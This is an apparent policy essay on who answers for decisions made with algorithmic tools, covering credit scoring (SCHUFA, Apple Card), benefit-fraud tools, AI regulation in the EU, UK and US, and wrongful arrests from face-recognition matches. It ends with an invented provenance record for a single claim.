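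The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's own case at first instance in late 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. It found that TeamBank had relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, although TeamBank had said the score was one consideration among many. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell OQ which of her data it used and why those data predict repayment, rank them by influence, and explain how changes to them would alter the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret, but general information is not enough. The regulator that had sided with SCHUFA must take action against it, though IHK Saarland notes that the regulator can choose how.

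### The Apple Card and American refusal letters

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. By the couple's account, customer-service staff could not explain the difference and attributed it to the algorithm. Staff then raised her limit to match his, still without giving a reason. Other customers reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

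In March 2021, the department reported that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can have quite different credit histories, and the law did not require the bank to treat them as one borrower. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs could identify for investigators the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, but the staff who spoke to customers didn't have this information. Customers therefore couldn't tell whether the decisions were lawful, and it was natural to suspect the algorithm.

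American law puts the duty to explain on the lender. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA said much the same when it turned OQ away. The statement does less harm in an American letter because the lender sending it has to give the reasons itself. A lender that buys a score must therefore get usable reasons from the vendor, most obviously through its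 contract.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders cannot use an algorithm so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they cannot tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the real reason. These circulars interpret the law without adding to it, so the duty to give specific reasons would remain even if the bureau withdrew them. A change of policy at the bureau can still affect how strictly anyone enforces the duty.

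States can also take enforcement action. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. These included that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for unfair effects, and that its use of the average loan default rate at an applicant's college put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A refusal letter that truthfully named the college as a reason would not have revealed this disadvantage, because each applicant sees only one decision and finding the pattern requires access to thousands.

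### How much a reason explains

A lender could explain the same refusal in two ways. One letter might give the reason as "length of credit history". Another might tell the applicant that her oldest account is 14 months old, and that she would have got the loan if it had been 24 months old and everything else had been the same. The first letter could meet the American standard because, under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The second is closer to what the European judges suggested, and she could use it to spot a mistake in her file or decide when to apply again.

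Even in the second letter, the company can pick the most reasonable-sounding of several changes that might each have got her the loan. The letter also doesn't explain why the lender wanted 24 months, a choice someone at the lender should answer for. And software can generate either letter without any employee having considered her application, so a reason code is no substitute for reasons the decision-maker writes personally.

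SCHUFA's new score replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve categories, each with published points that people can add up themselves. Yet complaints collected by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), include some from people whose rating fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" and who could not see why. One had more than €300,000 readily available. The complaints don't show how common this is, but they suggest that people who can check the calculation may still want to know why it is a fair way to judge them.

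Someone who gets a full explanation may still be unable to change the score. In *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), the regional court LG Landshut took the view that a score is a value judgment that cannot be "incorrect", so nobody has a right to have it corrected. The applicant can still dispute the input data or take her argument to the lender, but only if she knows a score was used. vzbv wants any company that refuses a contract or offers worse terms because of a score to disclose the score, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision. This modest duty would end the back-and-forth between lender and scoring company sooner than a lawsuit can.

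Duties to give reasons make it inadequate to simply cite the model's output, and they determine which company has to provide a better answer. They are less useful for checking whether the decision was good, because a lender can comply by giving a short list of accurate reason codes.

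## Deciding who answers for what before the tool is used

OQ spent years looking for an explanation partly because SCHUFA and the bank had never settled which of them would explain what. An organization can settle this for its own decision aid before the first case, while it can still change the design or withdraw from the contract.

The first step is to list the choices behind a recommendation, of which there are at least seven: buying the tool, choosing what it predicts, setting the threshold at which it flags a case, keeping its data current, setting employees' caseloads and the time allowed per case, deciding each case, and hearing appeals. Some are easy to miss. A "fraud" score may actually predict which claims past investigators marked as overpaid, including honest mistakes, because those were the records available. The threshold may be the vendor's default, but a ministry that keeps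 it has still chosen it, and someone there must be able to explain why.

The second step is to give each choice one named owner, who will explain it to anyone entitled to ask. The owner needs the authority to choose differently, enough information to know when to do so, and the time to use both. If the obvious candidate lacks any of these, the organization has to supply it or name someone who has all three.

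Suppose the ministry in the benefit case replaces its software with a tool that scores disability claims for likely fraud and flags the highest scores for a caseworker to check. Its table might look like this, with people's names in place of the job titles:

| Choice | Owner | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool | Director of benefits | Can refuse or end the contract | Independent test results; cost of working without the tool | Three-month trial before signing |
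| What it predicts | Head of fraud policy | Can redefine "fraud" or reject the model | How past investigators labelled claims | Review before launch, then yearly |
| Threshold | Head of claims operations | Can raise or lower it | Share of wrong flags at several thresholds | Monthly review |
| Current data | Data manager | Can suspend flags that rely on a stale source | Age and error rate of each source | Daily check |
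| Case volume and time per case | Regional manager | Can move staff or cap the number of flags | Minutes spent per file; size of the backlog | Weekly review |
| The single case | Caseworker | Can clear a claim without a manager's consent | The whole file and the grounds for the flag | 45 minutes per file |
| Appeals | Appeals officer outside the claims department | Can reverse a refusal and reopen similar ones | Everything the caseworker saw, plus the tool's records | Half a day per appeal |

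One owner's choice can undo another's. Say the ministry has 12 caseworkers who each spend six hours a day reading files. At 45 minutes a file, they can read 96 files a day. If the head of claims operations lowers the threshold and the tool starts flagging 150 claims a day, each file gets about 29 minutes, although nobody has decided to cut the reading time. Keeping 45 minutes would take seven more caseworkers. The ministry needs a rule that the threshold can't change until the regional manager agrees in writing that the staff can handle the resulting workload. If the two disagree, the director decides and answers for the result.

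The table also has to show who can question each owner. The caseworker and the appeals officer answer to the claimant. The others answer mainly to auditors and parliament, but a claimant may have a question for them too, such as why the tool flags so many back injuries. She shouldn't have to work out who is responsible for answering it. One office can take the question, find the right owner and send her that owner's answer by a fixed date.

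A small council may not have seven suitable people, so one person can be responsible for several choices. Appeals need a separate person, because an officer who set the threshold would be judging complaints about her own work. Someone must also answer for the table itself, or a minister could use it to shift blame to whichever official is named in the row. In this ministry, the minister answers for the table, having approved the names and the budget behind them.

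### Two bad allocations

The ministry could instead adopt a one-line policy that caseworkers are responsible for every decision made with the tool. Caseworkers would then own all seven rows but control only one. If an out-of-date income register produces 300 false flags, managers will question caseworkers about the refusals one at a time, and no caseworker can see that the 300 flags share a cause. The caseworkers take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone, and the register stays out of date. Some caseworkers will probably protect themselves by asking claimants for more documents, which makes honest claimants wait.

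Giving every decision to a committee creates a different problem, because no one person answers for the result. A 14-member AI board might approve the purchase, the prediction target and the threshold, and also hear complaints about all three. If the minutes record only that "the board agreed", each member can truthfully say that she had one vote of 14, and a director who wanted a harsh threshold can say that the board chose it. If the board meets quarterly, a fault in the data could also last three months before anyone with authority discusses it.

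A committee is still useful for bringing in lawyers, statisticians and people who know the claimants. The ministry can keep the committee but require one member to propose each setting under her own name, explain her reasons, and answer for the setting afterwards.

### What the vendor contract has to contain

An owner can have the authority to explain a decision but lack the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) traces this to the number of organizations involved. The deployer, the software vendor, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the record. Companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Vendors also update or replace hosted models, so a ministry that tested its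 tool in spring may be using a different model by autumn. Without a change log, nobody can establish which version flagged a particular claim.

The ministry should secure access to this evidence in the contract, because it will have much less bargaining power once a claimant has sued. The contract should require the vendor to hand over whatever it holds on a contested case within a set number of days, including the inputs, the model version and settings, and an explanation an appeals officer can follow. This duty should outlast the contract, because appeals often continue after it ends. The vendor also needs matching terms with its own suppliers, or it will promise records that another company has already deleted.

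The contract should require notice before any change to the model, thresholds or data sources, since any of these can alter who gets flagged. It should also give the ministry enough time to rerun its tests and the right to stay on the old version until it has done so.

The ministry should have grounds to refuse a contract if a confidentiality clause stops it from telling a claimant why the tool flagged her or showing a court how the tool works, since the law may require it to do so. A ban on publishing test results should also be grounds for refusal, because it similarly restricts auditors. A vendor may reasonably keep its source code from the public, and the contract can allow this while giving regulators and judges access.

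Vendors will also want the ministry to accept all liability. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are in a worse position to spot risks. Its principle is that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. By that standard, the vendor should pay for an error in its model and the ministry for a reckless threshold. But a clause about who pays doesn't ensure that the ministry can explain a decision to the claimant, even if the ministry is fully insured.

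A small council can't dictate terms to a large software company, but it can buy jointly with other councils or choose a simpler tool whose workings its own staff can explain. If neither is possible, it shouldn't use the company's tool for decisions it has a duty to justify.

### What the law requires of deployers in December 2026

An organization can't name the software as the owner. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to the reply, customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy, on a page the reply linked to, excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that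 the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The case was also easier than most because no employee came between the chatbot and the customer. A company with a decision aid can blame the person using it, so laws that specify what that person must have are more useful.

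The EU's AI Act sets out in advance who answers for what in uses it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and many decisions about public benefits. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also check that any input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If they use the system to make or assist decisions about people, they must tell those people.

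These duties cover only part of the ministry's table. They require a competent overseer and a check on data, but Article 26 doesn't make anyone responsible for the threshold or the caseload. It also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. "Support" could be read to include enough time per case, though the text doesn't mention time.

The duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and benefits, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. The annotated text of *Article 26* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates for the deployer duties.

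If a bank starts using a scoring tool before the December 2027 date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the tool's design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amended Act also requires a vendor and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. This requirement doesn't cover deployers, so a ministry that wants more than the vendor's instructions for use should still negotiate for it.

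### British law and the duty to inquire

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22C to the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, with effect from 5 February 2026. The article covers decisions that use personal data, have legal or similarly significant effects, and are made without "meaningful human involvement". The organization must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that the change is not retroactive. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information such as health data, which a disability claim would normally contain.

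Article 22C does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so organizations now have a direct legal reason to say that a human made the final decision. The Act weakens this incentive a little by requiring anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is close to the European Court of Justice's reasoning about SCHUFA. A caseworker's three-minute review of a score would be weak evidence of meaningful involvement. However, the government can define by regulation what counts.

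For decisions in which an official actually takes part, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) relies on the Tameside case. In 1976 the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives. This left little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan. He lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

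Huq argues that an official who relies on AI has the same duty to inquire, and that the inquiry should cover whether the system itself is suitable and reliable. The more the official relies on it, the more the authority needs to know. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils of trouble if they can't explain the provenance, relevance or quality of key inputs.

The weakness is that a court may demand little. Under later case law, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further questions would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system makes its reliability central to a rational decision. Huq's argument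 is good, but a judge would have to accept it, and an authority with one favourable test report might still win.

The duty is more useful for guiding design. A caseworker can't investigate a model's error rate between cases, but the director who buys the tool and the official who sets the threshold can. They should record what they learn where the caseworker and the appeals officer can read it.

### Rules for US federal agencies

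Federal agencies in the United States follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office. It classes AI as high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, which can be the case "whether there is or is not human oversight". Adding a reviewer alone therefore doesn't exempt an agency from the rules, though it might under Article 22C.

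The memorandum also requires large agencies to have a governance board, but agency heads must still enable trained and accountable officials to assess and accept the risk of each use, preferably officials who answer for the programme's outcome. Before deployment, the agency must test the tool and assess its impact. If it can't see the vendor's code, model or data, it must test the tool another way, such as by sending queries and studying the outputs. Such tests can show how often the tool errs, but they won't reconstruct a decision that an earlier version influenced. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists human oversight and remedies or appeals among the other required practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

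There are two ways around this. One is to say that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category needing more scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The other is a waiver. Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The officer must review the waiver every year and can't delegate the responsibility, and the agency must publish a summary. This handles exceptions fairly well because a named person has to justify each one. The Department of Homeland Security's new directive goes further and lets the chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its list of prohibited uses,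 according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

A standard clause for federal AI purchases became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that contractors must supply documentation and testing methods on request, but that these concern a presidential order on "unbiased AI principles". An agency that needs the record of one contested decision should ask for it separately. The person refused by that decision has less to rely on than the agency, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

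### Does naming owners drive errors underground?

Many people in aviation and medicine would object to a table of names. Staff who expect blame hide their mistakes, and the organization loses the reports it needs to prevent further mistakes. The "just culture" approach therefore protects front-line staff from punishment for honest errors, while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) offers some evidence for the worry. It found more recorded medication errors in better-led hospital units, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them, though it covered only eight units.

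The objection is to punishment, but people can be answerable without being punished. If a pilot promptly reports an inadvertent breach to a scheme run by NASA, the American aviation regulator can still find that she broke the rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension. The ministry could make a similar promise before launch. A caseworker who reports that she wrongly refused a claim would explain what happened and face no discipline, and the ministry would pay the claimant what it owed. Falsifying or concealing a record would still be a disciplinary matter.

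The promise has to cover both kinds of error. If the ministry forgives only those who followed a wrong flag, F falls, O stays the same, and caseworkers have even less reason to override. Forgiving both isn't enough either. If the ministry cuts F from 40 and O from 100 to 10 each, while c stays at 5, the caseworker's threshold for overriding is still (10 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 75%, because the effort of overriding is now larger relative to the penalties. Cutting c to 1 as well lowers the threshold to 55%, so an organization that punishes less also has to make overriding easy.

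Having to answer for a decision can also harm an official without any formal penalty, and an hour before a parliamentary committee can end a career. When a caseworker makes a mistake, the ministry can reply to the claimant in its own name and keep the caseworker's name in the internal record. Officials who choose the prediction target or the threshold have a much weaker claim to that protection, because they made those choices deliberately and had months to think. If the ministry kept their names and reasons confidential, claimants would again hear only that the system had flagged them.

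## Policing: face-recognition matches and undisclosed use of AI

A detective who applies for an arrest warrant has to sign the application, so a named person already answers for each of these arrests. But the application often doesn't mention the software that led the detective to the suspect, and a judge who doesn't know about the software can't ask how reliable it is.

### How a photograph produces a suspect

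A face-recognition search begins with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with the faces in a database and returns a ranked list of the people who look most like it. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Some databases hold mug shots or driver's licence photos, while the vendor Clearview AI searches billions of pictures copied from social media and other websites. Scientists have not agreed on what counts as a match, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), so vendors differ in how many candidates they show and how close the resemblance has to be.

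An examiner or detective picks one candidate from the list. The detective may then show a witness a line-up that includes that person's photo, or compare the two faces and write in a warrant application that police have identified the suspect.

Neither step adds much evidence. The software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, so a witness or detective who also sees a resemblance is only repeating the same test. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several people arrested this way, calls such a line-up "rigged" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). Evidence such as fingerprints or a phone's location at the time of the crime is independent, because an innocent lookalike would probably not share it with the culprit.

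### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. The ACLU's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024) contains an examiner's notes, apparently from this case. The examiner found the eyes, nose and mouth consistent but marked the hairline, forehead and eyebrows as "obstructed by hat".

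Detroit police showed a security contractor a photo line-up that included Williams, and the contractor picked him out. The contractor had not been in the store and had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the detective's warrant application left out the facts that would have shown how weak the search and the line-up were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

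Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a new set of rules, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) lays out:

- Police may search only in cases of serious violence or first-degree home invasion, which would exclude a shoplifting case like this one.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on any lead.
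- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. The line-up can't include the photo the search returned, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person.
- Before an arrest, the detective needs independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, plus written approval from two commanding officers.
- The detective must attach the lead report to any warrant request. It has to show the probe image before and after editing, and state how many other photos of the same person the database holds.

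Counting the other photos of a matched person in the database is an easy and useful check on the match. If the database holds six photos of a man and the search returned only one, the resemblance may come from that photo's angle or lighting.

Detroit police ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to figures the department gave BridgeDetroit. The department credits the new rules for the decline. Only one of the 2025 searches produced a lead. The settlement also required an audit of cases back to 2017. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but could not immediately summarise the findings, and that it had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest or conviction. The rules have made searches rarer, but without those figures it is hard to tell whether they have made the remaining ones safer.

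### What the Washington Post found in police files

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases where it had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said officers used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

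The 15 of 23 figure counts departments and covers only those that kept and released usable records. It doesn't measure the share of arrests that police made this way, or the share of departments nationally that made such arrests.

In one of these cases, a detective near St. Louis ran a face-recognition search on a blurry still of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask. The local policy included a warning that results were "nonscientific", but the detective built a case against one of the candidates, Christopher Gatlin. The victim, who had a brain injury from the attack, told officers he remembered very little. He first leaned towards another man's photo, then settled on Gatlin after an officer urged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor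 while on release. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

### Fargo and West Fargo

The newest well-documented case involves two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota. In spring 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo. Police in West Fargo ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They shared the result with Fargo police, where a detective obtained a warrant. According to PPC Land, the detective wrote in court papers that Lipps resembled the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps later sued, alleging that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance video.

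US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, where officials also dealt with alleged probation violations, before being transferred to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was free by Christmas Eve, after more than five months in custody.

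Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation. A week later he admitted mistakes (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). His detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photos as well as the photo on the fake ID, which might not have shown the face of the person carrying it. But Zibolski also blamed West Fargo's purchase of the software. He said Fargo's executives hadn't known about it and "would not have allowed that to be used" (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*).

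West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, replied that Fargo had asked for the information. His own detectives had not found enough evidence to charge anyone. He told KVRR that once his department passes on a possible suspect, it is the other agency's job to decide whether charges are justified (*Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*). Zibolski then conceded that the oversight was "on our part and not a reflection of the technology used" (WDAY Radio, *Cass Co. Sheriff & West Fargo Police Chief share concerns*).

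Clearview says its product "generates leads, it does not make identifications", according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

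Nielsen seems right that Fargo had the duty to investigate, as Zibolski eventually accepted. Fargo first responded by banning matches from other police departments and sending its searches through a state intelligence centre, which according to Nielsen also uses Clearview. But the detectives were mistaken about which photo West Fargo had used for its search. A report like Detroit's, with the probe image attached, would have shown them the right photo.

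### "Investigative lead only"

Vendors and police policies usually describe a match as an investigative lead and forbid officers to treat it as an identification. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adopted after the Lipps case, does the same. The rule is sound, but it also gives the vendor and the department a convenient blame shield, because they can say they never claimed the match identified anyone, even when the detective tells the judge that police have identified the suspect.

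A software suggestion can become an identification within a few sentences. In 2020 a bank investigator looking into fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland wrote to police in one county that an alert on Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, "suggested, using facial recognition software", a woman named Kimberlee Williams. The memo, quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026), said that comparing her arrest photos with the bank's images then "resulted in the identification of Williams". It did not say who ran the facial recognition search. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, the investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, without mentioning the software. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

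Detroit's history suggests the label does little by itself. From 2019 its policy labelled a match as only a lead and barred arrests based solely on one. In February 2023 Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. The ACLU of Maryland says police had received this kind of warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. A detective can satisfy a ban on relying "solely" on a match by adding a line-up, even though the line-up tests the same resemblance. The 2024 rules close that gap by barring arrests based only on a match plus a line-up.

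Clearview's contracts may even encourage concealment. Some contracts that The Washington Post obtained forbid police from using search results in "any court filing". The ban supports the company's claim that it only supplies leads, but it also gives a detective a reason to leave the match out of a warrant application, where the judge most needs to see it.

Courts may make the label less useful to detectives. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police had arrested for check fraud in 2024. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which can protect officials from personal liability.

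According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads, but the arrest does not seem to be just one detective's lapse. The Washington Post had found four earlier or similar arrests in Florence on uncorroborated matches, and the local prosecutor had defended letting officers "use common sense". A detective has more control than a caseworker with three minutes per file, since he can check where a suspect was before asking for a warrant. But supervisors who allowed several such arrests should also be held accountable.

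### The police case for the tool

Police say face recognition has helped them solve cases they might not have solved otherwise. Federal investigators used it in their investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk.

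Face-recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. One of the wrongful arrests came from a correct match. A bank in Miami had given police footage of the wrong customer, and the search accurately identified him. More accurate software would not have prevented that arrest, but checking the time of his transaction could have.

No one has independently tested how accurate the software is when officers choose from a list generated from poor surveillance images. Federal testing in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. Miami's numbers don't show how many of its leads were wrong or how many convictions depended on the tool. By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests nationwide, but nobody can calculate an error rate from that without knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes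 went unnoticed.

The strongest example in the police's favor is the Capitol investigation, where investigators also gathered phone location data and social media posts. It supports using face recognition to find people worth investigating, which Detroit's rules still allow.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, considered whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police gave the group a report citing a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never happened. The group barred the supporters.

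In December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that the force had used AI to prepare the report and blamed "social media scraping", according to Briefly's *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake*. He also told MPs that the error came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. In January 2026 he wrote to the MPs to apologise and say that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

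By then the government had asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to investigate. While Guildford was still denying any use of AI, another interviewee told the inquiry that the football match was "an AI hallucination", according to Commsrisk. On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026). He then retired, according to Feedbagel's *UK Police Blame Microsoft Copilot AI for Fabricated Football Match*, and the force suspended its use of the tool.

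Guildford may have believed what he first told MPs, but his answer still left them asking about the wrong source. Naming Copilot explains where the false match came from, but not why nobody at the force checked whether the match had taken place before using it to argue for a ban.

### Signs in the case file

An auditor can start with the log of face-recognition searches and check whether each resulting case file mentions the tool. When The Washington Post compared Miami's logs with public records and interviews, it found that police had disclosed the tool's use to only about one in 16 of the people arrested. Some of those searches had purposes other than identifying a suspect, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. The auditor should therefore also check whether the suspect's name first appears in the file before or after the search.

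Vague phrases are another warning sign. Officers wrote that they had identified people "through investigative means" or "by utilization of investigative databases". In Louisiana, a detective swore that a "credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, but the source was face-recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail. The auditor should ask the officer who or what the source was, and look for a record of it.

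Sometimes the omission is official policy. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each search result. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville, Texas, said its reports don't normally list every tool or database. Leaving out a tool is reasonable when it confirmed an address, but much less so when it supplied the suspect's name. By contrast, police in Arvada, Colorado, provided records showing that they had disclosed every use since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022.

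A department's log can also be incomplete, because officers may ask someone else to run the search. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies. West Fargo ran the search in the Lipps case, and in Kimberlee Williams's case the search came from an unnamed person on an email list. An auditor who finds a suspect's name with no explanation of how the detective got it should therefore read the detective's messages to other agencies and to the victim's bank.

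## Provenance logging: recording how a recommendation was made and used

A provenance log is a record of the data, model version, settings and human actions behind one decision. A good one lets an outsider find out, without relying on anyone's memory, what information the software used, what it produced, what the decision-maker saw and did, and who set the conditions she worked under. Without a log, an auditor may have to read through a detective's messages to find where a name came from, which the software could have recorded when it ran the search.

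Outsiders often cannot trace data after it passes from one organization to another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, therefore proposed recording where data comes from, how each system processes it and which later decisions it affects. In the benefit case, an outdated entry in an income register might pass through the vendor's model and become a reason for refusal without the vendor or the caseworker knowing it is wrong. A record of the entry's path can show who was responsible for it. Singh and colleagues note that such records can also clear people who acted properly, which gives honest staff a reason to want the records kept.

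Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start the record earlier, when an organization decides to buy or build the system. They draw on English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether officials reached a decision properly and seldom whether it was the right one. A judge can often assess the process without understanding the model, for example by checking whether officials ignored relevant facts. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, also wants records to show both why people built a system and what it did. The record of a single claim can still be short if it links to the purchase papers, the test results and the reasons for the threshold.

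### One claim on record

The table below is an invented record for the woman with the back injury. In this version of the case, the ministry sends its caseworkers flagged and unflagged claims together, and the screen hides the tool's output until the caseworker has entered a first judgment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 18204, opened 9 March at 10:00 |
| Input data | Claim form, received 2 March; income register, copy dated 14 November |
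| Model | Vendor's version 4.2, settings file 17 |
| Threshold | 0.70; the head of claims operations set it on 12 January |
| First judgment | 10:05, pay |
| Exact output | 10:06, "Score 0.74. Check for fraud. Main factor: undeclared income" |
| Uncertainty shown | None |
| Documents opened | Claim form, 5 minutes; income entry, 2 minutes; medical report, not opened |
| Warning | "Income data over 90 days old"; the data manager dismissed it on 13 February, the caseworker at 10:08 |
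| Second judgment | 10:09, refuse |
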